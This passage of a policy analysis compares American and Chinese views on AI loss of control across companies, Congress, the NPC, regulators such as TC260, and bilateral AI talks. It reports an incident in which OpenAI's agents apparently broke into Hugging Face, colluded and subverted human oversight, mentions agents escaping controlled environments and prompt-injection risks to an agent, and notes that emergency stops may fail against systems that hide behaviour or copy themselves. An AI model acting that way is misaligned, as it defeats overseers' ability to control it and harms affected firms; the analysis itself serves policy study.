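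Scientists do not speak for the companies either. A December article, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala 2026), is about experts at a forum in Hong Kong. One of them, Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount" and that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. So he rejected a general slowdown but accepted limits on the systems most relevant to loss of control.

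The chiefs' own statements offer very little to compare. Liang put his name to the DeepSeek paper that called the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy", but that description concerns current products and does not predict that people will lose control of advanced AI. The heads of Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI are not known for any statement on the subject comparable to Amodei's or Altman's. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that senior executives in Chinese AI have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure, but this covers only one policy and does not show what they think of the danger.

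### Why Chinese companies may be quiet

Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best international ones, and that the most advanced Chinese models still relied largely on foreign hardware in data centres abroad. Safety tests also use computing power, so a company with less of it may run fewer. But publishing the results of completed tests or giving a speech takes almost none, so the shortage can explain limited testing much better than it can explain why a company says little publicly.

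Chinese companies also have less money. The latest funding rounds valued Moonshot AI at about $50 billion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, 25 times as much. OpenAI ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, less than a sixth of what Anthropic raised in its public offering. Chinese companies also earn little at home from text models and increasingly depend on foreign customers, so a delay could hurt them more.

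DeepSeek is a partial exception. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation that rests partly on expected state support. It should therefore survive a pause more easily than a start-up that needs sales, yet it was one of the two companies leading the autumn rush of releases. Lack of money is probably not its main reason for carrying on.

Political caution explains some of the silence. After the foreign ministry dismissed the American calls as "fearmongering" on 14 September, a Chinese founder who publicly agreed with Amodei would have been contradicting the government. But Xi had used the word *shikong* about AI in July, so executives could safely have repeated his warning without endorsing a slowdown. They may also have worried that saying their own models could escape control would invite regulators to restrict them.

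Distance from the frontier may matter more. Huawei's Eric Xu raised this possibility, and Chinese laboratories tend to define artificial general intelligence modestly, as AI "smart enough to do human work". Executives who think this way have less reason to expect a system that nobody can stop. If distance is the explanation, Chinese companies should become more cautious as their models improve. The timing of the four steps in September and October fits this, since they followed the release of Kimi K3 and other strong models. But the steps could also have been a reaction to the Hugging Face attack or to new pressure from regulators.

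Some of the difference between American and Chinese chiefs may also come from whether they have lost control of their own systems, at least briefly. Altman started talking about pacing after OpenAI's agents had broken into another firm, and no Chinese company is publicly known to have had an accident like that.

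## Do the legislatures differ?

By early December 2026, neither the US Congress nor China's National People's Congress (NPC) had turned AI companies' voluntary precautions against loss of control into legal duties. A few members of the US Congress are openly alarmed and have written bills or opened inquiries. NPC deputies' views are much harder to know because they rarely disagree with the leadership in public.

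### The bills in Congress

Three bills and one inquiry bear on loss of control:

| Measure | Sponsors | Link to loss of control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | Requires tests for it | Not law |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Bernie Sanders (independent), Senate | Indirect | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee |
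| Inquiry into OpenAI, September 2026 | Hawley | Asks about agents "going rogue" | Answers due 1 October |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders, and Greg Casar (Democrat) in the House | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI | Not law |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill deals with the subject most directly. The Department of Energy would run the tests, and a developer that released an advanced model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill defines loss of control loosely enough to include an AI that breaks its operators' rules or acts outside its intended scope. The Hugging Face attack would count under this definition, although it does not meet the stricter scientific one.

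Sanders and Casar's bill is much more drastic. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A perfectly obedient machine could meet either test, so the ban covers more than loss of control. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has only "exceeds" instead of "matches or exceeds". This higher bar would matter a great deal to a company whose model was roughly as good as a person.

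Other parts of the bill relate more directly to loss of control. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". Casar said the bill would also halt work on recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to pause advanced development until the department had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

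Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on the 23rd. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing, since the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, are aligned in opposing data centres. But opponents of data centres often have other worries, such as noise and electricity bills.

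### Hawley's inquiry

Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a letter on 9 September with 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, he called the agents' "autonomous collusion and subversion of human oversight" alarming. He was more alarmed by what he saw as evidence that OpenAI knew about the behaviour and let the tests continue.

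MeriTalk points out that the outside assessment Hawley cited, by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, did not establish when OpenAI found out. His accusation therefore went further than the assessment supported. His request for more information was better justified, because the assessors could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity.

Democrats asked questions too. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models. House members had asked OpenAI to hand over its internal incident logs by 24 August, but the company provided only some of them, a week late.

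Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) describes the Senate investigation as a "mild concession" to public opposition. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine has a reason to want harsher treatment. But the article also reports that most bills to regulate AI had not had a committee vote, which is good evidence that congressional leaders did not treat the subject as urgent.

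A senator risks little by opening an inquiry. Hawley's inquiry is still somewhat better evidence of belief than Van Hollen's letter, because Hawley belongs to the president's party and Trump has resisted closer oversight of AI. But Hawley has campaigned against large technology companies for years, so he would have had reasons to pursue OpenAI even if he thought loss of control unlikely.

### How many members are worried?

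Sanders, Hawley, Blumenthal and Van Hollen are four of 100 senators. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a bipartisan group of 10 House members who urged their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills, citing cases in which AI agents had escaped from controlled environments. Adding Casar and Yassamin Ansari, who wanted a pause, gives at most 12 of 435 representatives, or less than 3%.

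This counts only members who took some visible step, and the number who privately worry is probably higher. Some heard Hinton's briefing in September but sponsored nothing. It would still be a mistake to treat Sanders or Hawley as typical of Congress. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, but his sponsorship of a bill does not commit the caucus's other members to it.

Members of Congress generally agree that AI needs rules, but they have passed few. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little to follow up.

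### Competition with China

The most worried members also want to keep China behind, which can conflict with keeping AI under control. Hawley proposed a bill in January 2025 to ban trade in AI technology with China and stop American companies from doing AI research with Chinese partners. The bill could have outlawed joint projects between American and Chinese researchers on keeping AI under control. Under such a ban, if a Chinese laboratory were the first to lose control of a dangerous system, Americans would know less about the system and have fewer contacts at the laboratory.

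Sanders has been more willing to listen to Chinese experts, and shared a panel with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi in April 2026. His bill with Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but it would also use export controls to stop other countries from developing superintelligence. China already resents American controls on chips, so more controls could make an agreement harder to reach. Sanders and Casar could answer that the controls are a fallback in case diplomacy fails.

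Congress has found it easier to act against China than against the risk of losing control of AI. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would further restrict China's access to chipmaking machines, according to Fudan University. Most bills to regulate AI were still waiting for a vote. One committee vote is limited evidence of the whole chamber's priorities, but it fits the pattern among the presidents and companies, who usually fear losing to China more than losing control of AI.

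### What the November elections changed

The Democrats' victory changed who can investigate AI companies more than it changed which laws can pass. Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January 2027, though a Democratic successor could continue his inquiry.

Every bill that has not passed expires when the new Congress begins on 3 January, so Sanders, Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce theirs. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any that passed. Democrats also disagree about how far to go. Van Hollen's request for information was far milder than a ban, and a Democratic majority might not vote for Sanders's bill even if Trump would sign it.

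California, New York and Illinois have moved faster than Congress and passed their own AI laws. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report serious incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The largest developers must also publish safety plans. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The state laws are stronger than anything Congress has passed on the subject, though Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones that they largely "ask companies to come up with their own safety plan" and then follow it.

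### What the National People's Congress does

The NPC has almost 3,000 deputies, who meet for about a week each March. Its Standing Committee handles most legislation during the rest of the year. In 2025 the committee met six times, for a total of 24 days, according to Changhao's *Year in Review* for the newsletter NPC Observer.

In China, ministries usually draft the laws. ADVANT Nctm (2026), a law firm, reports that the Ministry of Public Security drafted a traffic law amendment and the central bank drafted changes to the law that governs the bank. Table.Media's *State Council* (2026) reports that the government and the Party approved the cabinet's legislative agenda for 2026. Most of the argument is over by the time deputies vote. According to NPC Observer (2026), a law they passed in March 2026 on how China draws up its five-year plans spells out the Party's authority in detail.

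Deputies can also propose bills, and they submitted 268 in 2025. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* lists an AI law among the recurring proposals on which the NPC's committees reported no meaningful progress. Some deputies therefore want an AI law, but they may want it to protect artists' copyright or help local companies, so the proposals are weak evidence of worry about loss of control.

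### No rush to a general AI law

In 2023 and 2024 the State Council announced that ministries were preparing a draft AI law for the Standing Committee. The 2025 plan omitted the draft law and included only a commitment to advance "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the unofficial drafts, argued that the approach was evolving and had not stalled. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, she expected small, targeted rules and changes to existing laws first, and a comprehensive law later.

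China's signals on AI legislation were mixed in 2026. In March the Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen research" on it, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Two months later China Daily's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) began its account of the committee's agenda with road traffic, teachers, social assistance, healthcare and childcare. But in a plan released the same day, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in the National Law Review's translation. MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) reports that a vice-minister of justice repeated the commitment to comprehensive legislation later that month.

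These statements are compatible if the ministries are working on a draft and the NPC is waiting for it. They also make the 2025 reading of "no rush" somewhat dated. Bills that reach the schedule tend to move quickly. By ADVANT Nctm's count, only four of the 16 drafts due to go to the Standing Committee under the 2025 plan were still pending when the 2026 plan came out. Moving an AI law from "research" to that schedule would strongly suggest that China's leaders wanted one soon, though not necessarily out of concern about loss of control.

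"Healthy development" covers both promoting and restraining AI. The five-year plan that went before the NPC in March calls for safe and orderly development, but The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) also describes a programme to bring AI into 90% of the economy by 2030.

The Standing Committee has made one small change to national law. In October 2025 it added Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China found that the article created no binding duties for developers and addressed no specific AI risk.

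### The scholars' drafts

Scholars have written unofficial drafts of a Chinese AI law, which foreigners sometimes mistake for government bills. Neither ministries nor deputies have to adopt any of them. Researchers led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first one in August 2023. It included the principle that people must always be able to supervise and control AI, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used similar language two months later. This principle is relevant to loss of control, but it doesn't specify what a developer must test or when to shut a system down.

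Zhou and Zhang Linghan later wrote an article in *Science* with other legal experts and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and warned of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, which is a separate danger from loss of control. In 2025, one expert draft added protections for whistleblowers, according to AI Safety in China. These protections could help regulators learn about a loss of control that a company wanted to hide.

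The newest draft came from Zhejiang University in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) ("Zhejiang University's proposed AI law is released") introduces the draft with questions about artists' copyright, deepfake videos and liability for a chatbot's mistakes. Academics told Caixin that the draft is also meant to reduce duplicated paperwork and the burden on small companies. The Chinese legal debate therefore extends well beyond runaway AI.

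### Can anyone compare the two?

Neither Congress nor the NPC has imposed a binding national duty on developers to prevent loss of control, but for different reasons. Congress is divided and faces a hostile president, while the NPC is waiting for a draft from the ministries.

Their members' beliefs are not comparable. Hawley can contradict Trump and keep his seat, so his letter is evidence of what he thinks, or at least of what he expects Missouri voters to like. An NPC deputy has little to gain from speaking out before the leadership has settled its position. The NPC would probably look much the same from outside whether most deputies were terrified of losing control of AI or had never thought about it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* finds that Chinese authorities take the possibility seriously enough to plan for it, so the NPC's silence is not a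 sign that the authorities are unconcerned.

So a fair comparison should leave the NPC's entry blank. If China passes an AI law with rules on loss of control, the law will be better evidence of concern among Xi and the ministries that drafted it than among the deputies who voted for it.

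## Do civilian regulators and diplomats differ?

The National People's Congress is waiting for ministries to draft an AI law, so the ministries and the bodies around them are a better place to look for Chinese concern about loss of control. Chinese civilian bodies have written more about the subject than American ones under Trump. But most of this is voluntary guidance, and China's binding rules are still mainly about content. The two countries' negotiators agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to alert each other to incidents, but did not define "incident".

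### TC260's frameworks

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as a declaration that treated AI moving beyond human control as an extreme case. The drafters had in mind future systems that might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. This scenario is close to the strict definition of loss of control, and TC260 published it almost two years before Xi publicly used the word *shikong* about AI.

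Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the Cyberspace Administration guided the work and that TC260 released the framework with China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT. The framework's acknowledgements include research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. So the framework represents what a coalition of experts would accept under the main regulator's guidance, not the private opinion of any one official.

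The second version has a new appendix on trustworthy AI, in which human control comes first. The drafters say people should keep "final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For extreme situations, they suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control", which are ways to stop a system at once. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the attention to extreme risks was among the most important changes, mentioning both weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

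An emergency stop is a sensible precaution but a fairly weak answer to the strict version of the problem. It works on a faulty system that does not resist, but it might not stop one that hid its behaviour or had already copied itself to another company's computers.

Version 2.0 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The phrase refers to the risk that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make such weapons. This is misuse, so the phrase could easily mislead someone who searches the English text for keywords.

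Version 2.0 of the framework is not binding, and it covers nearly 30 risks without making clear which the Party cares about most. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the main concern, as it has been in China's binding AI rules so far. They also think the framework was written mostly for Chinese readers, which makes it better evidence of real concern than a text for foreigners would be. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, and the first version had already led to technical standards in China, although the release also came a week before the United Nations General Assembly met.

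Those standards show how guidance can become binding in China, and what tends to become binding first. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. By October, standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect, though labelling does nothing to keep an AI system under control. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. That standard could eventually require more of the most capable models.

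Version 3.0 was out by 23 September 2026, when Concordia AI published a briefing on what it revealed ahead of Trump's summit with Xi at the White House the next day. The timing might suggest that Beijing wanted to look responsible, though TC260 had also released both earlier versions in September. A new edition alone is not evidence that officials had become more worried about loss of control. A binding standard requiring developers to test for it would be stronger evidence, but neither of the first two versions had led to one by the time of Sheehan and Singer's article.

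### What the regulators spend their time on

A week after version 2.0, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. AI Safety in China reports that they set out how to classify, grade and handle incidents but did not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. They deal with harmful content, data and cyberattacks. TC260 had just recommended emergency stops for extreme situations, so one might have expected the guidelines to cover an AI that would not stop. Different teams may have drafted the two documents, but the omission is still a sign that TC260 had not yet included loss of control in its more practical work.

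Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 later gave AI safety its own group, announced on 20 March 2026 and chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. Until then, a group that also handled subjects such as quantum computing had done most of this work. One vice-chair comes from CNCERT and another from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. At the first meeting, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks. Four days later, TC260 listed its priorities for the year, including agent safety, guardrails, data protection and services that imitate human personalities. The list did not name loss of control, although work on agents could well cover part of it.

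That spring, Chinese officials had a practical reason to think about AI agents, because OpenClaw, a program that lets an agent operate a user's computer and online accounts, had spread quickly in China. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, that some plug-ins were malicious, and that the agent could misunderstand what its user wanted. TC260 then drafted a guide covering its use from installation to removal. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, said a good agent should be an "honest risk communicator" and not just a flashy tool that can do everything.

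In this case, several agencies responded quickly to a real product. Most of the dangers they named involve an outsider attacking the agent, which is more a security problem than loss of control. An agent misunderstanding its user is a little closer to loss of control, but it is usually just a reliability problem. Regulators in any country would probably start with problems people were already having.

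### Conflicting evidence from China

Four pieces of evidence from late 2025 to September 2026 seem to disagree about how seriously Chinese officials and their advisers take loss of control:

| Date | Who | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | CAICT | Ranks it a medium-to-low priority |
| February 2026 | CAICT | Adds it to a test suite |
| July 2026 | Regulators, as Graylin's contacts describe them | Focus on content and information security |
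| September 2026 | China's AI regulator, as Concordia AI reports | Flags it as a risk |

CAICT's two entries are compatible, since a body can think loss of control is unlikely soon and still want to test for early signs. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, adds a frontier safety category covering whether models are self-aware, deceive people, escape control or help with dangerous misuse.

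The change in February 2026 also partly returned CAICT to its plan of two years earlier. According to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, CAICT's original benchmark of April 2024 included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT then narrowed what it published, and its results for the first quarter of 2025 dealt only with hallucination, in which a model invents facts. CAICT may not put the 2026 change fully into practice, since Concordia AI found that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories. It was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest or publish the results.

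In the third entry, from Graylin and colleagues, people close to the regulators told Graylin in Shanghai that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He concluded that the authorities mainly cared whether AI output followed the state's content rules, and that American proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support in Beijing. He thought proposals to stop criminals from using AI to carry out cyberattacks or make weapons had a better chance.

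Less than two months later, on 10 September, Concordia AI headlined a briefing "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". AIxBio means the dangers of combining AI with biology, and the regulator is presumably the Cyberspace Administration. A regulator can flag a risk without ranking it above others or making a rule about it, so Graylin could still be right about what the agency's staff mostly worked on.

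The agencies' different jobs explain much of the gap between CAICT and the regulators. CAICT tests models and writes reports, so it can easily add a distant danger to its list of things to test. The Cyberspace Administration enforces rules, and its officials are likely to get into more trouble over a chatbot that insults the leadership today than over a system that might escape control in 2035. Grouping the two as "Chinese regulators" would hide this difference.

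The difference between the July and September entries is more likely due to timing, because both concern regulators. Xi gave his speech on forestalling loss of control while Graylin was in Shanghai, and a few days later OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A regulator that had said little about loss of control in early July therefore had good reason to mention it by September. It is hard to be sure that anyone changed their mind, though, because Graylin was reporting private conversations and Concordia AI was writing about a regulator that had flagged the risk. The Cyberspace Administration had also guided version 2.0 a year earlier, so officials there knew of the danger well before Xi spoke.

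### The American agencies

No American agency has the Cyberspace Administration's power over AI companies. Four civilian bodies share the subject, and only one of them tests models:

| Body | What it examines or does | Is loss of control in its remit? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests American and foreign models for security risks | Not by name, but it could fit |
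| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president and sets research priorities | Partly, as a research problem |
| State Department | Negotiates with other governments | Only if talks cover it |
| Treasury | Protects the financial system and leads the AI talks with China | Only through the talks |

The Commerce Department's centre began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the department renamed it and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. Most of this work concerns misuse and espionage. The requirement that risks be demonstrable probably discouraged work on loss of control in 2025, when most of the evidence came from laboratory experiments, but it became less of an obstacle after OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

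In September 2025, the centre studied DeepSeek's models and found that agents built on them were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions than agents built on American ones. It also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's claims. This resembles the Chinese practice of checking models' political content, though the American testers were not preparing to punish a company for it.

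The White House science office came closest to addressing loss of control in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which it helped write. The plan recommends research into how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them resist attack. Its stated reason is that people cannot reliably predict what advanced models will do, which makes the models hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The research is therefore meant to allow wider use of AI, and the recommendation requires nothing of AI companies.

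Neither the State Department nor the Treasury has a laboratory for testing AI. The Treasury's interest began with risks to the financial system. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Bessent warned in the spring that AI could be used to attack American banks at scale. This is again a concern about misuse, which a finance minister would have even if he had never heard of loss of control.

The fairest comparison is between TC260 and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that includes the testing centre. Sheehan and Singer liken TC260's framework to the institute's AI Risk Management Framework because both are voluntary guidance. The American framework covers the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour, which resembles the Chinese circuit breakers. But Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into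 binding standards much faster. By late 2025, Chinese standards writers had gone further on loss of control, at least on paper. They also had a quicker way to make companies act on it, though they had not yet used it for this purpose.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies.

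In their public accounts of the meeting, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. Four participants have said that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as a nearly theoretical problem. This fits Chris McGuire's complaint that China sent diplomats to a meeting of technical experts, although China's planning agency was also represented.

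The participants probably described the Geneva meeting accurately, but their account is weaker evidence about the Chinese government as a whole. Four months later, TC260 published its first framework, which included the passage on AI seizing control from people. Such a document takes time to write, so some of the people drafting it were probably thinking about the danger while Yang was in Geneva. The simplest explanation is that the delegates came from the foreign ministry, while the people worried about loss of control worked for a standards committee. A diplomat who handles relations with Washington would naturally care more about chips, and might also call a risk theoretical to avoid conceding anything to the country that had raised it.

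There was no second round of talks, but the first had a modest result later that year, when Biden and Xi agreed to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, continued to support the idea of talks. In December 2025 he published the article "China and America Must Get Serious About AI Risk", which Concordia AI included in a reading list.

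### The 2026 dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. These would be the first direct official talks on AI safety in two years. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

The two governments put different people in charge this time. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) ("Commerce ministry: China and the US hold their first dialogue on AI") says Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session, in New York in September, as part of the regular trade talks. The commerce ministry called it the first dialogue, but it was the first only under the trade arrangements. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) says the same round also covered tariff cuts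 and new councils on trade and investment.

A finance minister and a vice-premier who handles trade took over AI risk from security officials and diplomats. Both have better access to their presidents than Chhabra or Yang had, which makes an agreement more likely. But they also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so they could exchange concessions on AI risk for concessions on those issues. Neither man runs an agency that tests models, so they would need help with technical decisions from the Commerce Department's centre or bodies such as TC260.

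Loss of control was at least nominally on the agenda. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) ("China and the US to restart AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen") reported on 21 September that the talks aimed at a consensus on major risks such as out-of-control agents. This counts against Graylin's prediction that the subject would make no progress with Beijing. However, the article does not show which side asked to include the subject, and it would have been odd to leave it out after the Hugging Face attack.

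After the White House summit, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. This was still unsettled by mid-November. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line.

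The channel could be more useful for loss of control than for most other dangers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by accident. The affected country would see what looked like a deliberate attack, and it is unclear how the other government could prove otherwise. A quick call would help if that government knew the agents came from its country. OpenAI took about a week to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, so Washington might have nothing to report at first in a similar case.

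In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("Yuyuan Tantian: what the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, suggested three subjects for the November talks. It wanted the two sides to agree on which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. It also wanted rules on which incidents each side must report, how soon and with what information, and some consequence for failing to report. Third, it wanted China and other countries to have a fuller part in discussions of AI. A person involved in the talks on the Chinese side told the account that the two governments had left specific problems for November because time was short in September.

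This proposal is much more concrete than anything the two governments have published, and it focuses on loss of control. But a state media account can suggest an idea without committing any ministry to it. Graylin heard a similar proposal in Shanghai, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and procedures to avoid collisions while remaining enemies. He also found that Chinese participants doubted that the United States would keep its promises.

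### Disagreements in Washington

Before the September summit, Trump's officials disagreed about whether to negotiate with China on AI. Bessent was the leading advocate of talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his speech of 10 November, in which he said he hoped to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, and warned against illusions about their differences.

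Opposing official talks between the US and China on AI does not mean being indifferent to the risk, and the same is true of Beijing's reluctance to accept limits. Sceptics of official dialogue could point to the talks in Geneva. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May that Trump was right to raise AI in Beijing, but acknowledged that official dialogue had attracted "appropriate skepticism", including from former American officials.

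In the days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to AI technology. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Treasury and the State Department both helped draft the new restrictions. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero blamed the restrictions on "newly exposed divisions" in the administration. Bessent's Treasury was therefore preparing to discuss shared risks with China while helping to write rules to hold it back.

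### The charge of "fearmongering"

In mid-September, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown as "fearmongering", but two weeks later a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was willing to continue talking to the United States about AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he called China a "solution contributor" and again wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. The "fearmongering" remark is the ministry's best known on the subject, but read alone it suggests that Chinese diplomats thought the danger was invented.

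The summit may have softened the ministry's tone, but the subject had also changed. The first remark was a response to a plan that came with chip controls, while Guo was asked about a dialogue that Xi had just agreed to. Neither remark is good evidence of what Chinese diplomats privately think about loss of control.

American diplomats have also rejected proposals from the other side. When the UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, with two Chinese members, the United States called it "a significant overreach". The objection was to the UN's role, not to the idea that AI is dangerous. Each foreign service tends to reject forums or plans that would help the other country, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how much either side fears AI.

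### The November round

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not settle the details, including what counts as an incident. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent described a spoken understanding about military decisions, but VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement.

The officials' own round was due a week later, on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue begins"), which said that the two sides were again preparing it through the trade talks. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) was already proposing in Caixin that the next subject be what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, no outcome was publicly known, and neither side had publicly confirmed that the meeting had taken place. If it was delayed, the reason may have been the new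 chip restrictions and China's threat of countermeasures rather than AI risk. If the officials did meet, the most useful result would have been an agreed description of serious loss of control, because without one each government can decide for itself whether an accident is worth a call.

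## Do the armed forces and security services differ?

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article about the dangers of AI in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. His ministry handles foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and its ministers seldom write at length about a technology. Chen lists six dangers, and AI escaping human control isn't one of them, although the Los Angeles Times reported that he had warned that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Communist Party control.

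His article illustrates how little the public record reveals about this group. Soldiers and spies in both countries write mainly about enemies who use AI and about weapons that go wrong. There is too little evidence to say which country's services worry more about loss of control.

### Chen's six dangers

Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) ("China's state security minister Chen Yixin raises six AI risks") gives the title of the article, which calls for a "security barrier" around AI and for its healthy and orderly development. The financial site JRJ reprinted the passage on risks in *人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("AI development brings six risks and challenges"). Sorting the dangers by who causes the harm makes it easier to check for loss of control:

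| Danger | Who or what causes the harm | Closest point to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" who spread deepfakes and rumours | None |
| Cyberattacks | Countries and organisations with hacking models | Attack and defence become fully automatic |
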